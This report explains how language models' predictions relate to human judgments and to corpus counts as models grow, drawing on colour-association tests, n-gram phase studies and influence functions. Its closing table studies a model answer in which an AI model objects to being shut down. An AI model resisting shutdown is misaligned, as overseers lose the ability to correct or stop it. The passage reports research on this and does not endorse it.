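# Does scale make language models more like people or more like their training text?

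## Two things a language model can be compared with

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, based on the text before it. Familiar chatbots are language models with further training. Developers build a language model from a very large body of text, the corpus, by gradually adjusting the program's settings so that it gives more probability to the words that actually come next. Better prediction might make a model more like people, since people wrote most of the corpus. It might instead make the model more like the text at the expense of its likeness to people, because what people write differs from what they believe, judge and do. Researchers have compared models of different sizes with both people and text, and the trends differ. Much of the disagreement arises because "like the text" and "like people" each cover several quite different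 measurements.

### Predicting and counting

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) starts with an unfinished sentence, "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are plausible next words, and refrigerator is not. A language model expresses such judgments as probabilities, assigning one to every entry in its vocabulary so that they add up to one. To write text, the model draws an entry according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text.

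The entries are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "preposterous", which might be split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". Most writers say "word" when they mean token, which matters little until someone compares scores between models.

A model's parameters are its adjustable settings, and its size is the number of parameters. Chang and Bergen put the usual range in 2023 at 100 million to 500 billion. "Scale" is a looser term that also includes the amount of training text and computation. All three tend to grow together, because a developer with a fixed computing budget does best by giving a larger model proportionally more text. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way, usually on the same data.

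A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests. Researchers can still ask a base model a question by writing text that the answer would naturally continue, such as "Most bananas are". This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains some.

The simplest language models are tables of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram probability is the share of the occurrences of a given n−1 words that are followed by a particular word. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. "Want" occurs 927 times and is followed by "to" 608 times, so the two-word (bigram) probability of "to" after "want" is 608/927, or about 0.66. A unigram probability is a word's frequency regardless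 of context.

Counting becomes less reliable as the context gets longer, because most long sentences are new and even the whole web is too small to give good counts for them. An n-gram model therefore uses only the last few words. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's models, instead treats words that occur in similar contexts as similar, so it can give sensible probabilities after a sequence that nobody has written before. Counts of short sequences are still popular with researchers because anyone can look them up.

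### What a lower loss means

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is also the smallest number of bits that can encode the word for a receiver who has the same model.

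Averaging surprisal over a text gives the cross-entropy, which is the "loss" that training reduces. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the calculation for "I really like chocolate" by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to "chocolate" after "I really like", doing the same for the other words, and averaging. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy (2 to the power of the cross-entropy, if the unit is bits). A model that gives equal probability to three colours has a perplexity of 3 on any list of those colours. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on other text from the newspaper. Perplexity was 962 for the unigram model, 170 with one word of context and 109 with two.

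How does the loss bear on the choice between people and text? Write p for the distribution of next words in the text and q for the model's distribution. The cross-entropy is −Σ p log q. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits it in two:

```
−Σ p log q   =   −Σ p log p   +   Σ p log (p/q)

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text
```

The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

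Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the other four, 1/64. The entropy of the result is 2 bits. A model that gives each horse a 1/8 chance has a cross-entropy of 3 bits, which is the sum of those 2 bits and 1 bit of divergence from the true chances. Changing the model can change only the divergence. On a fixed text, then, every reduction in loss is a reduction in divergence, and a model with lower loss is closer to the text's full next-word distribution.

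By this measure, models have been getting closer to text for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) describes training OpenAI's models as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, of a very large corpus. It reports the base models' losses on a sample of the company's own code that was held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

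This does not show that models become like the text and unlike people. The distribution p cannot be read off the corpus, because it includes contexts that never occurred there, so the test has to use held-out text. The divergence is also an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. A model can improve on that average and still get worse at some rare context, and experimenters' questions are often rare contexts. A larger difficulty is that the text's distribution may agree with people where the text's word counts do not.

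### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how things are and how often people write about them. In Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Their program for extracting general facts from text extracted the fact that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

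Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. If listeners assume that pencils are yellow, speakers mention a pencil's color only when it is something else, such as blue. Speakers also mention things because they are interesting. Plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycles crash far more often per mile travelled.

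The standard example for language models is the colour of bananas. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, point out that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus. They also gave RoBERTa, a fairly small model from 2019, a sentence about the colour of most bananas with the colour left blank. It ranked green highest, which matches the text rather than the world. But Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found mixed results for models of that generation. The models were better than the corpus at estimating the frequency of common things that people leave unsaid, but they overestimated the frequency of very rare things even more than the corpus did.

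Text contains indirect evidence of facts that people leave unsaid, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have them. A model that has to predict whole sentences can use this evidence, which a count of adjective-noun pairs misses.

### One corpus, two answers

In an invented example, a corpus contains "green banana" 60 times and "yellow banana" 40 times. The phrase "most bananas are" appears ten times, followed by "yellow" nine times and "green" once. Bananas are green according to the pair counts, but yellow according to the next-word distribution after "most bananas are".

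Suppose two models get the prompt "most bananas are". The first follows the pair counts, assigning 0.6 to green and 0.4 to yellow, and its average surprisal on the ten real continuations is about 1.26 bits. The second assigns 0.1 to green and 0.9 to yellow, and its average is about 0.47 bits, which is the lowest possible because it equals the entropy of the text at that point. Training that lowers the loss here brings a model's predictions closer to the text, which moves them away from the pair counts and towards the answer people would give.

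A perfect model of this corpus would reproduce both statistics. When generating freely, it would produce "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", and it would complete "most bananas are" with "yellow" nine times in ten. A model would get the colour wrong only if it applied the phrase frequencies from free text to the sentence about most bananas.

Whether real corpora resemble the invented one is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues found that the largest models they tested come closer to people's colour judgments than to pair counts, but they also raise the possibility that real corpora do resemble it. A large model may have memorised longer passages that give the typical colour, or it may have learned how writers use words like "most". Neither would show up in counts of two or three words.

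So "corpus-like" needs a qualifier every time, and there are three to choose from:

- Close to the corpus's short-sequence counts, as when a model calls bananas green because "green banana" is the commoner phrase.
- Close to its full next-word distribution, which is what the loss on held-out text measures.
- Copied from it word for word.

A model can copy its training text and still predict new text badly. Jurafsky and Martin trained a four-word model on Shakespeare's works, which run to only 884,647 words, and it produced "It cannot be but so", which appears in *King John*. The corpus contains just six continuations of "It cannot be", so the model can produce little except quotations. The same model would fail on new text because it gives zero probability to any sequence it has not seen, and a single zero makes the surprisal infinite.

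"Human-like" also has several meanings. An experimenter can ask people for a considered judgment, such as the usual colour of a banana, and compare the model's answer with the majority's. The experimenter can also compare the spread of answers, in which case a model that calls every apple red fails to match a population that divides between red and green. Cloze probability is the share of people who supply a given word when asked to continue a sentence. Reading times and brain recordings measure people's responses as they take in a text, mostly without any decision by the reader. Other studies use moral choices, survey answers or mistakes in reasoning. On the last of these, a model can become more human-like by becoming less accurate. These measures can disagree even for one person. Someone who readily says that bananas are yellow may well read "green banana" without slowing down, because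 the phrase is familiar.

The same caution applies to the term "inverse scaling", which means that larger models do worse on some measure. A larger model that matches the pair counts in its training text less closely may still match people's judgments better.

### People and text overlap

People and text resemble each other, so they are not opposite ends of a line with each model somewhere between them. Liu and colleagues compared people's ratings of how well each of eleven colours fits each of 521 objects with the Google Books counts. The rank correlation was 0.44, on a measure that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Some resemblance is to be expected, because people write the text and also learn from it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites work on blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals match the inadequate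 information in what sighted people say.

A small model that ranks colours almost at random correlates with neither the human ratings nor the counts. If scaling it up made it match the human ratings exactly, its correlation with the counts would also rise to 0.44. Likewise, if it came to match the counts exactly, its correlation with the ratings would rise to 0.44. A rise in one correlation is therefore poor evidence of a fall in the other.

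Google's T5 family shows movement in both directions. Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of it with no worked examples in the prompt:

| T5 model size (parameters) | Correlation with people | Correlation with Google Books counts |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 3 billion | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 11 billion | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Both correlations rise from the smallest model to the middle one and fall from the middle one to the largest. A researcher who measured only one correlation would miss that the other moved in the same direction. The informative tests either report both comparisons or use items, like bananas, for which people's answers differ from the counts.

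### Why compare within a family

This report asks what changes as a model grows, so the models compared should differ mainly in size. Liu and colleagues note that the model families T5, GPT-3 (from OpenAI) and PaLM (from Google) also differ in architecture and, to an unknown extent, in training text. They recommend drawing conclusions from large and small models in the same family, which generally share training data. If a large model from one developer matches people better than a small model from another, the reason may be size or a difference in training text, such as how many children's books it included.

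Jurafsky and Martin warn that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. Suppose a model's prediction gives a word 12 bits of surprisal. If the word is one token, the average is 12 bits per token, but if the vocabulary splits it into three, the average is 4, even though the model predicted the word no better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem about OpenAI's published losses, which may not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Those losses also span four years of changing data and methods, so they are good evidence that newer models predict held-out code better, but much weaker evidence about the effect of size alone.

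Even comparisons within a model family are imperfect. Liu and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the sizes of the GPT-3 models they tested because OpenAI did not disclose them. When a developer trains its larger models on more text, a trend across model sizes also partly reflects the amount of training data.

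## Typical colours: one test with both comparisons

Liu and colleagues compared models of 350 million to 540 billion parameters with both people's judgments and word counts for the same 521 objects. They concluded that the largest models had begun to agree more with people's judgments and less with the counts. Their results support the shift towards people well, but the shift away from the counts is small, and in GPT-3 and PaLM it appears only when the prompt contains worked examples.

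### What smaller models had shown

The result surprised people because earlier work had suggested the opposite. Shwartz and Choi used US statistics to estimate how many times people breathe, eat, marry or die in a lifetime. They compared these estimates with Google's word counts and with the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three models from 2018 and 2019. The word counts had a divergence of 2.94 from the estimates. All three models were further away, with RoBERTa at 3.08 and BERT and GPT-2 both at 3.77. BERT's score for dying was far too high, possibly because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

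They also hid the colour word in 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had BERT and RoBERTa fill it in. Always guessing the most common colour for the noun gave the right answer 35.8% of the time. BERT's score rose from 51.9% in its smaller version to 56.4% in its larger one, and RoBERTa's rose from 49.0% to 55.4%. The right answer was whatever colour the Wikipedia writer used, even if it was unusual for the noun. The larger versions therefore matched the text more closely, but the test didn't compare them with people.

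The human ratings and the 521 objects come from the Color Dataset (CoDa), which Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built for *The World of an Octopus* (2021). Paid workers in the United States saw the name of an object and rated, from 1 to 5, how often it comes in each of eleven basic colours. The researchers scaled each worker's ratings to add up to one and averaged them across workers. Lemons, for example, came out 73% yellow. Every batch contained spinach, and the researchers threw out batches in which spinach was 50% green or less. They also removed ten stray ratings, such as one from a worker who rated stop signs equally red, yellow and green and had probably confused them with traffic lights.

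CoDa sorts its objects into 198 with a single typical colour (carrots, spinach), 208 with a few (apples, street lights) and 115 that can be almost any colour (shirts, cars). If writers leave out the obvious, they should mention colour least for the single-coloured objects, and they do. In Google Books, a colour word comes before the object's name in 5.6% of its occurrences for single-coloured objects and 20.3% for the any-colour group.

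Paik and colleagues then tested fourteen text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. On average, the models' colour rankings correlated with people's at 0.40 to 0.43, depending on the group of objects, and with the Google Books counts at about 0.63. The researchers took this as evidence that training on text alone limits language understanding. But their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and even in this range bigger models tended to pick people's top colour more often. GPT-2's accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 27.1% to 36.1%, and RoBERTa's went from 28.0% to 37.6%. Accuracy for the second version of ALBERT rose less regularly, going from 20.9% to 28.8%, 25.2% and then 31.8% as size increased.

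Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) made a stronger claim about size in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They took typical colours, shapes and materials from labelled photographs and concluded that larger models are no better at identifying them. On colour, the photograph labels were much closer to CoDa's human ratings (0.64) than colours mined from Wikipedia were (0.33), so they were a reasonable standard. But the conclusion about size rests on two pairs of models: a smaller and larger BERT, and a smaller and larger Oscar, a BERT-like model trained on captioned images.

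The colour results do not fit it very well either. With hand-written prompts, BERT's correlation with the photograph labels rose from 0.26 to 0.38 with size, and Oscar's rose from 0.26 to 0.32. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the prompts for each model, the smaller BERT reached 0.48 and the larger one stayed at 0.38. The larger BERT's entry is identical before and after optimisation, including the standard deviation and accuracy, while the other three models improved a great deal. This may be a copying error. If so, most of the colour evidence that greater size doesn't help is unreliable, although Oscar's two sizes did finish level at 0.58.

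### The test on larger models

Liu and colleagues reused CoDa's ratings and counts but tested different models. Their prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", with "bananas" replaced by the name of each object in turn. For each object, they ranked the eleven colour words by the probability the model gave to each as the next word. Accuracy is the share of objects for which the model's top-ranked colour is the one people rated highest. One correlation compares the model's whole ranking with people's ratings, and the other compares it with the number of times each colour precedes the object's name in Google Books.

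In the five-shot version, the prompt began with five other objects and their colours. The researchers drew these at random from CoDa and filled in the colour that people had rated highest. The results were:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Correlation with people | Correlation with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 770 million | 17.9% | 0.207 | 0.118 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 42.4% | 0.478 | 0.603 |
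| T5 | 11 billion | 48.0% | 0.534 | 0.541 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20.5% | 0.254 | 0.422 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.371 | 0.519 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.471 | 0.571 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.623 | 0.559 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.523 | 0.620 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.619 | 0.611 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.662 | 0.601 |

The correlation with people rises with each increase in model size in all three families. The correlation with the counts rises and then dips in T5 and GPT-3, and falls from 0.620 to 0.601 in PaLM. The smallest GPT-3 and PaLM models are closer to the counts than to people, and the largest are closer to people. Liu and colleagues describe a sequence in which a small model fits the counts badly, a medium one fits them better, and beyond some size further growth improves the fit to people rather than to the counts.

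The accuracies give stronger evidence than the correlations. The most common colour in the counts matches people's top colour for 87 of the 198 single-coloured objects (43.9%). The largest GPT-3 model gives people's top colour for 163 (82.3%). Even if those 163 include all 87, the model must match people on at least 76 objects for which, as with the banana, a different colour is most common in the counts. For the largest PaLM model, which got 80.8% right, the minimum is 73.

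The real agreement is probably higher than 80%. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors on single-coloured objects and found one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others were matters of opinion, such as whether mangoes are orange or yellow, or whether sinks are grey or white.

The GPT-3 models are unlikely to have copied their answers from CoDa, because it appeared in October 2021 and their training data ended in June 2021 or earlier. PaLM's training data might have included CoDa, but PaLM did about as well as GPT-3, so there is no sign that this helped.

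### Without worked examples

The picture changes when the five examples are removed from the prompt:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Correlation with people | Correlation with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 17.9% | 0.203 | 0.488 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 27.6% | 0.278 | 0.580 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 33.6% | 0.410 | 0.635 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 55.5% | 0.528 | 0.650 |
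| PaLM | 8 billion | 29.6% | 0.347 | 0.615 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 34.2% | 0.335 | 0.644 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 42.6% | 0.440 | 0.663 |

In this table, the correlation with the counts rises with every increase in size, and for every model it is higher than the correlation with people. The models also get closer to people as they grow, though PaLM does so only with its last increase in size.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main table, several cells in the columns for Spearman's correlation contain Kendall's tau, a different rank correlation that usually gives lower numbers. For example, the largest GPT-3 model's zero-shot correlation with people is listed as 0.43 instead of 0.53. The paper's conclusion is based on the five-shot figures, which are nearly free of this error.

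The five-shot version seems the better test, even though its prompt contains human answers. The colours of five objects give a model almost no information about the colours of the other 516, but they can make clear that the task is to name the usual colour. Adding the examples raised the largest PaLM model's correlation with people from 0.440 to 0.662 and lowered its correlation with the counts from 0.663 to 0.601. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the knowledge that produced the better answers was already in the model.

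A model can learn both the pair counts and people's answers, as in the invented banana corpus, and the prompt affects which dominates. The zero-shot results fairly measure what a model does with a bare sentence, while the five-shot results come closer to measuring what it has learned about colours.

### Separating the two resemblances

People's own ratings score 0.442 against the Google Books counts, so the baseline for the models is 0.442 rather than zero. The largest PaLM model scores 0.601 with five examples. It has become much more like people, but it still matches the counts more closely than people do.

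A partial correlation gives a rough idea of how much each resemblance owes to the other. It estimates the correlation between two things once a third is held constant. Write m for the model, h for the human ratings and n for the n-gram counts:

```
r(m,h given n)  =  [ r(m,h) − r(m,n) × r(h,n) ]  /  √[ (1 − r(m,n)²) × (1 − r(h,n)²) ]
```

For the 8-billion-parameter PaLM with five examples, the numerator is 0.523 − 0.620 × 0.442, or 0.249. The denominator is the square root of 0.616 × 0.805, or 0.704. The result is 0.35. For the 540-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 0.396 / 0.717, or 0.55. Swapping h and n in the formula gives the model's resemblance to the counts with people's ratings held constant. Here are both figures for the smallest and largest models in each family:

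| Models compared | Examples in prompt | With people, counts held constant | With counts, people held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion to 540 billion | five | 0.35 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.46 |
| PaLM, 8 billion to 540 billion | none | 0.11 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion | five | 0.08 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion | none | −0.02 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.55 |

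These numbers are only illustrative. Each published correlation is an average over hundreds of objects, and a partial correlation of averages can differ from the average of the partial correlations. A proper calculation would need the rankings for each object. The counts are also a noisy measure of what was in the training text, so holding them constant does not fully remove the text's influence.

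Still, in all four rows the larger model resembles people more, beyond what the counts explain. Its resemblance to the counts is lower in one row and higher in three. Scaling up these two families clearly brought the models closer to people, but it did not reliably take them further from short-sequence counts.

### The word "most"

Liu and colleagues also varied the wording, and this gives some evidence about how a text-only model gets the colours right. They replaced "most" in the zero-shot prompt and measured how often the largest GPT-3 model still chose the typical colour:

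| Prompt begins | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It is known that most bananas | 55.5% |
| It is known that all bananas | 49.9% |
| It is known that bananas | 46.3% |
| It is known that some bananas | 27.3% |
| It is known that few bananas | 22.5% |
| It is known that no bananas | 14.0% |

(Bananas stand in for all 521 objects.) A model that ranked colours by pair counts would score the same on every line, because the counts for "green banana" and "yellow banana" do not depend on how the sentence starts. The falling scores are also desirable, because "few bananas are yellow" is false and a good model should complete "few bananas are" with some other colour. The model appears to have picked up how writers use words like "few", as the researchers suggested, though it may also have memorised longer passages that state the typical colour.

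They ran this test only on the 175-billion-parameter model. Repeating it on the three smaller GPT-3 models would have shown whether sensitivity to "most" grows with size.

Other changes of wording also affected accuracy. The ungrammatical prompt "It is common sense that the color of most bananas are" raised it by 6.7 points, to 62.2%. That is as large as the five-shot gain from PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model to its 540-billion-parameter model. Small differences between model sizes therefore deserve little weight, because a model's score depends partly on the prompt.

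The effect is much bigger for small models. Paik and colleagues used many prompts and kept the best result for each object, which gave the larger RoBERTa its 37.6%. When Liu and colleagues gave it their single prompt, it scored 7.3%, slightly below the 9.1% expected from guessing among eleven colours. The reported advantage of large models over earlier small ones therefore compares scores from two different procedures, though the difference in procedure favours the small models.

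### Weaknesses in the comparison with text

The Google Books counts stand in for the models' actual training corpora, none of which were counted, and this puts an unknown ceiling on the correlation. The Wikipedia and Google Books counts correlate at only 0.665. If PaLM's training text resembles Google Books about as much as Wikipedia does, a model that copied its own corpus's pair counts exactly would score roughly 0.67 against Google Books. The largest PaLM model scores 0.663 without examples. We can't tell from the published figures whether its correlation levelled off because it had stopped following pair counts more closely or because it had nearly reached the ceiling.

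Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that counts from a better corpus would have come near 80% on single-coloured objects. That seems right, since Wikipedia's counts score 25.3% on these objects in Paik and colleagues' analysis, which is lower than the Google Books counts. Using Wikipedia's counts as the stand-in for the training text also leaves the five-shot trends much the same. PaLM's correlation with them falls from 0.449 to 0.407 as it grows, and GPT-3's rises from 0.312 to 0.409 before dropping to 0.359.

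The counts cover only two- and three-word sequences in which a colour comes before the object, so they include "yellow banana" but miss "the banana was yellow". They also pick up names. In Zhang and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the top colour for penguins was blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin, while people said black. A model may depart from such counts because it matches the rest of the corpus. The experiment can show that a model departs from short-sequence counts, but it doesn't measure how close the model is to the full next-word distribution or check for passages copied word for word.

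A correlation over eleven colours gives weight even to colours nobody associates with the object. Whether a model ranks purple above pink for carrots affects the score as much as some more sensible comparisons do. With the single prompt, the larger RoBERTa had a correlation of 0.559 with the counts even though its first choices were no better than guesses. This is another reason to trust the accuracies on single-coloured objects more than a change of one or two hundredths in a correlation.

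The test also covers few models. PaLM and T5 come in three sizes each and GPT-3 in four, and only two of the ten models have more than 100 billion parameters. GPT-3's five-shot correlation with the counts falls in a single step, from 0.571 to 0.559, with no error margin. That fall may not be due to size, because the largest GPT-3 model had training data up to June 2021 and the three smaller ones only up to October 2019. PaLM is therefore better evidence on size, but its decline is also small, at 0.019.

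### Later colour tests

Searches for a repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026 found none. Later work has taken up parts of it.

For *ImageNetVC*, Xia, Dong and colleagues (2023) had people look at photographs of 1,000 kinds of object to produce harder questions, such as "What is the color of a Samoyed's body?" ChatGPT answered 58.0% of the colour questions correctly without examples and 67.9% with them, while people answered 91.2% correctly. On a different set of questions, about whether objects have certain parts, text-only models with fewer than 1.3 billion parameters scored close to chance, and above that size accuracy rose gradually. This agrees with the earlier study's finding that larger models were closer to people. Xia and colleagues did not compare the models with word counts, so their results can't be used to test the earlier finding that larger models were further from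 those counts.

*Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) compares GPT-4 with people's ratings of how strongly colours go with concepts, including abstract ones. It also points out that web pages contain codes for the colours a browser displays, next to the text they illustrate. A text-only model can learn about colour from these codes, which counts of English phrases such as "yellow banana" miss. The study tests only one model, so it cannot show a trend with size.

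Recent studies address other questions. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tests models that take images as well as text. It varies how much of a line drawing is filled with a colour to find the point at which a model calls the object by that colour. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) is about explaining models' internal states, but it finds each noun's two most frequent colours using counts from RedPajama, an openly available training corpus. The 2022 experiment lacked such counts. With them, and with models of several sizes trained on the same corpus, researchers could run the comparison without a stand-in.

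## Word-sequence counts and copied text as models grow

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used counts from the models' own training text, which the colour test lacked. They found that larger models' predictions end up further from the counts of very short word sequences than smaller models' predictions do. Larger models also copy more training passages word for word. The two trends are compatible because a model can recite a passage only by departing from the short-sequence counts at many of its words.

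### Counts from the models' own corpus

Most of the models came from the Pythia family, which has ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their developers trained all ten on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, called the Pile, so differences between them should mostly reflect size. They also released copies saved during training, and Michaelov and colleagues tested twenty copies of each model. Michaelov and colleagues also tested two sizes of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained on a collection of web pages, and small models of their own with three different architectures. In total they tested 1,418 models, counting each saved copy separately.

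The researchers took sentences from the web, discarded any that appeared in the training corpora, and picked one word from each of the rest. For about 78,000 such words, they compared the log-probability each model gave the word with the log of its n-gram probability, using sequences of one to five words.

Many five-word sequences never occur even in a huge corpus. The researchers handled this with a method called Stupid Backoff, which drops the earliest words of the context one at a time until the remaining sequence occurs in the corpus, and multiplies the score by 0.4 for each word dropped. For example, if the corpus never contains "overripe bananas are brown", the method looks for "bananas are brown". If that occurs 3 times and "bananas are" occurs 60 times, "brown" gets a score of 0.4 × 3/60, or 0.02. If "bananas are brown" were missing too, the score would be 0.4 × 0.4 times the share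 of occurrences of "are" that are followed by "brown". The scores of all possible next words don't add up to one, so they aren't true probabilities, but on a very large corpus they work about as well as more careful estimates.

Every model went through the same phases. Early in training, its predictions correlated best with word frequency. The correlation with two-word counts peaked next, followed by the correlations with counts of longer sequences. As a model came to match the counts of longer sequences, it matched those of shorter ones less well, and this drop was greater in larger models. By the end of training, small models matched the five-word counts about as well as large models did, but still matched the counts of shorter sequences better.

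This is clearer evidence than the colour test that models move away from short-sequence counts as they grow. It isn't evidence that they become more like people, because the study has no human measure and part of the larger models' shift was towards longer sequences from the same text.

### Why size could have this effect

A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000 word frequencies to learn, 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. A neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each, but it must distinguish two contexts before it can predict different words after them. A model with 14 million parameters can make relatively few such distinctions. In the many contexts it can't distinguish, its best prediction stays close to a word's overall frequency or to what usually follows the last word. A larger model can make finer distinctions, and each one moves some of its predictions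 away from the counts of single words and pairs.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest limited capacity as an explanation but did not test it directly. The timing of the phases gives it mixed support. Larger Pythia models mostly went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later.

But a larger model can match the counts of short word sequences more closely than a smaller one. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model gives to each order of pairs such as "men and women", which writers could put in either order, with that order's frequency in large web corpora. It uses 75 pairs in each of eight languages. The measure of disagreement, which is zero when model and corpus match exactly, fell from 0.102 for a Llama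 model with 3 billion parameters to 0.076 for one with 8 billion, and from 0.109 to 0.088 between Qwen models with 4 and 14 billion. It hardly changed between two Gemma models (0.116 and 0.113), and in English the larger Gemma was slightly further from the corpus.

These results fit with the Pythia results. Both orders of "men and women" are grammatical and mean the same thing, so most of what a model can learn about them is how often writers use each one. As a model's loss falls, its predictions should move closer to the counts of short word sequences where those counts predict the text well, and away from them where a longer context predicts better.

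### The 98% figure

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from just three properties of a word: its frequency, its five-word probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They measured similarity with fastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. "Pilot", for example, should score high after a mention of an aeroplane. A weighted sum of the three properties explained up to 98% of the variance in log-probability from word to word.

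That figure is a peak from early in training, when word frequency had its strongest influence and the model had learned little beyond which words are common. The peak ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on the model. The share explained then fell, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but it never went below 50% again. For a fully trained large model, "at least half" is therefore a better summary than "98%".

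Even the lower figure is striking, since three crude measures account for so much of what a model with billions of parameters does. But it doesn't show that the model works by looking up counts. Five-word counts predict the next word in real text fairly well, so any good predictor will often match them. The half that the counts don't account for may matter more than its size suggests, because the largest models, which the three measures fit least well, did best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The words also came from ordinary sentences, so we can infer little from the figure about rare questions on which the counts are misleading, such as the colour of bananas.

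The weights in the sum show that, even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified. This bias was weaker in larger models but did not disappear.

Replacing the counts from a model's own corpus with counts from the other corpus changed these results little. This is mildly reassuring about the colour test, which used Google Books as a stand-in for the models' training text. However, "green banana" is much rarer than most sequences in ordinary sentences, and counts of rare sequences probably vary more between corpora.

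### Shared words or shared ideas

Counts can't detect what a model learns from a passage that expresses the same idea in other words. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approached this by asking which training passages do most to make a given answer probable. An influence function estimates how much the log-probability of the answer would change if the model had seen one more copy of a passage in training:

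```
influence  =  − ∇log p(answer)  ·  H⁻¹  ·  ∇loss(passage)
```

The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the passage would push the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move, so its inverse shrinks the push in directions where that loss would rise sharply. The first gradient converts the resulting change in parameters into a change in the answer's log-probability. An influence of 1 means the answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, so the researchers had to approximate it.

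They searched at least 10 million training passages for most of their experiments and compared models of up to four sizes. Some of the influential passages they found for the smallest and largest were:

| Answer | Model with 810 million parameters | Model with 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | News about a government with "no right to continue existing" | A scene from a novel in which a crew must leave the computer Hal |
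| The number of hair clips Natalia sold | A court case about clips on an elevator | A worked example about average numbers of friends |
| An AI assistant refuses to trade safety for helpfulness | A comment on parody that includes "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing safe goals for AI |
| A spoof biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |

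The passages that influenced the small model share words with the answer (Nickelback appears in the spoof biography), while those that influenced the large model share its subject or style. In the smallest model, English passages that influenced an English answer had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but this influence grew with each larger model.

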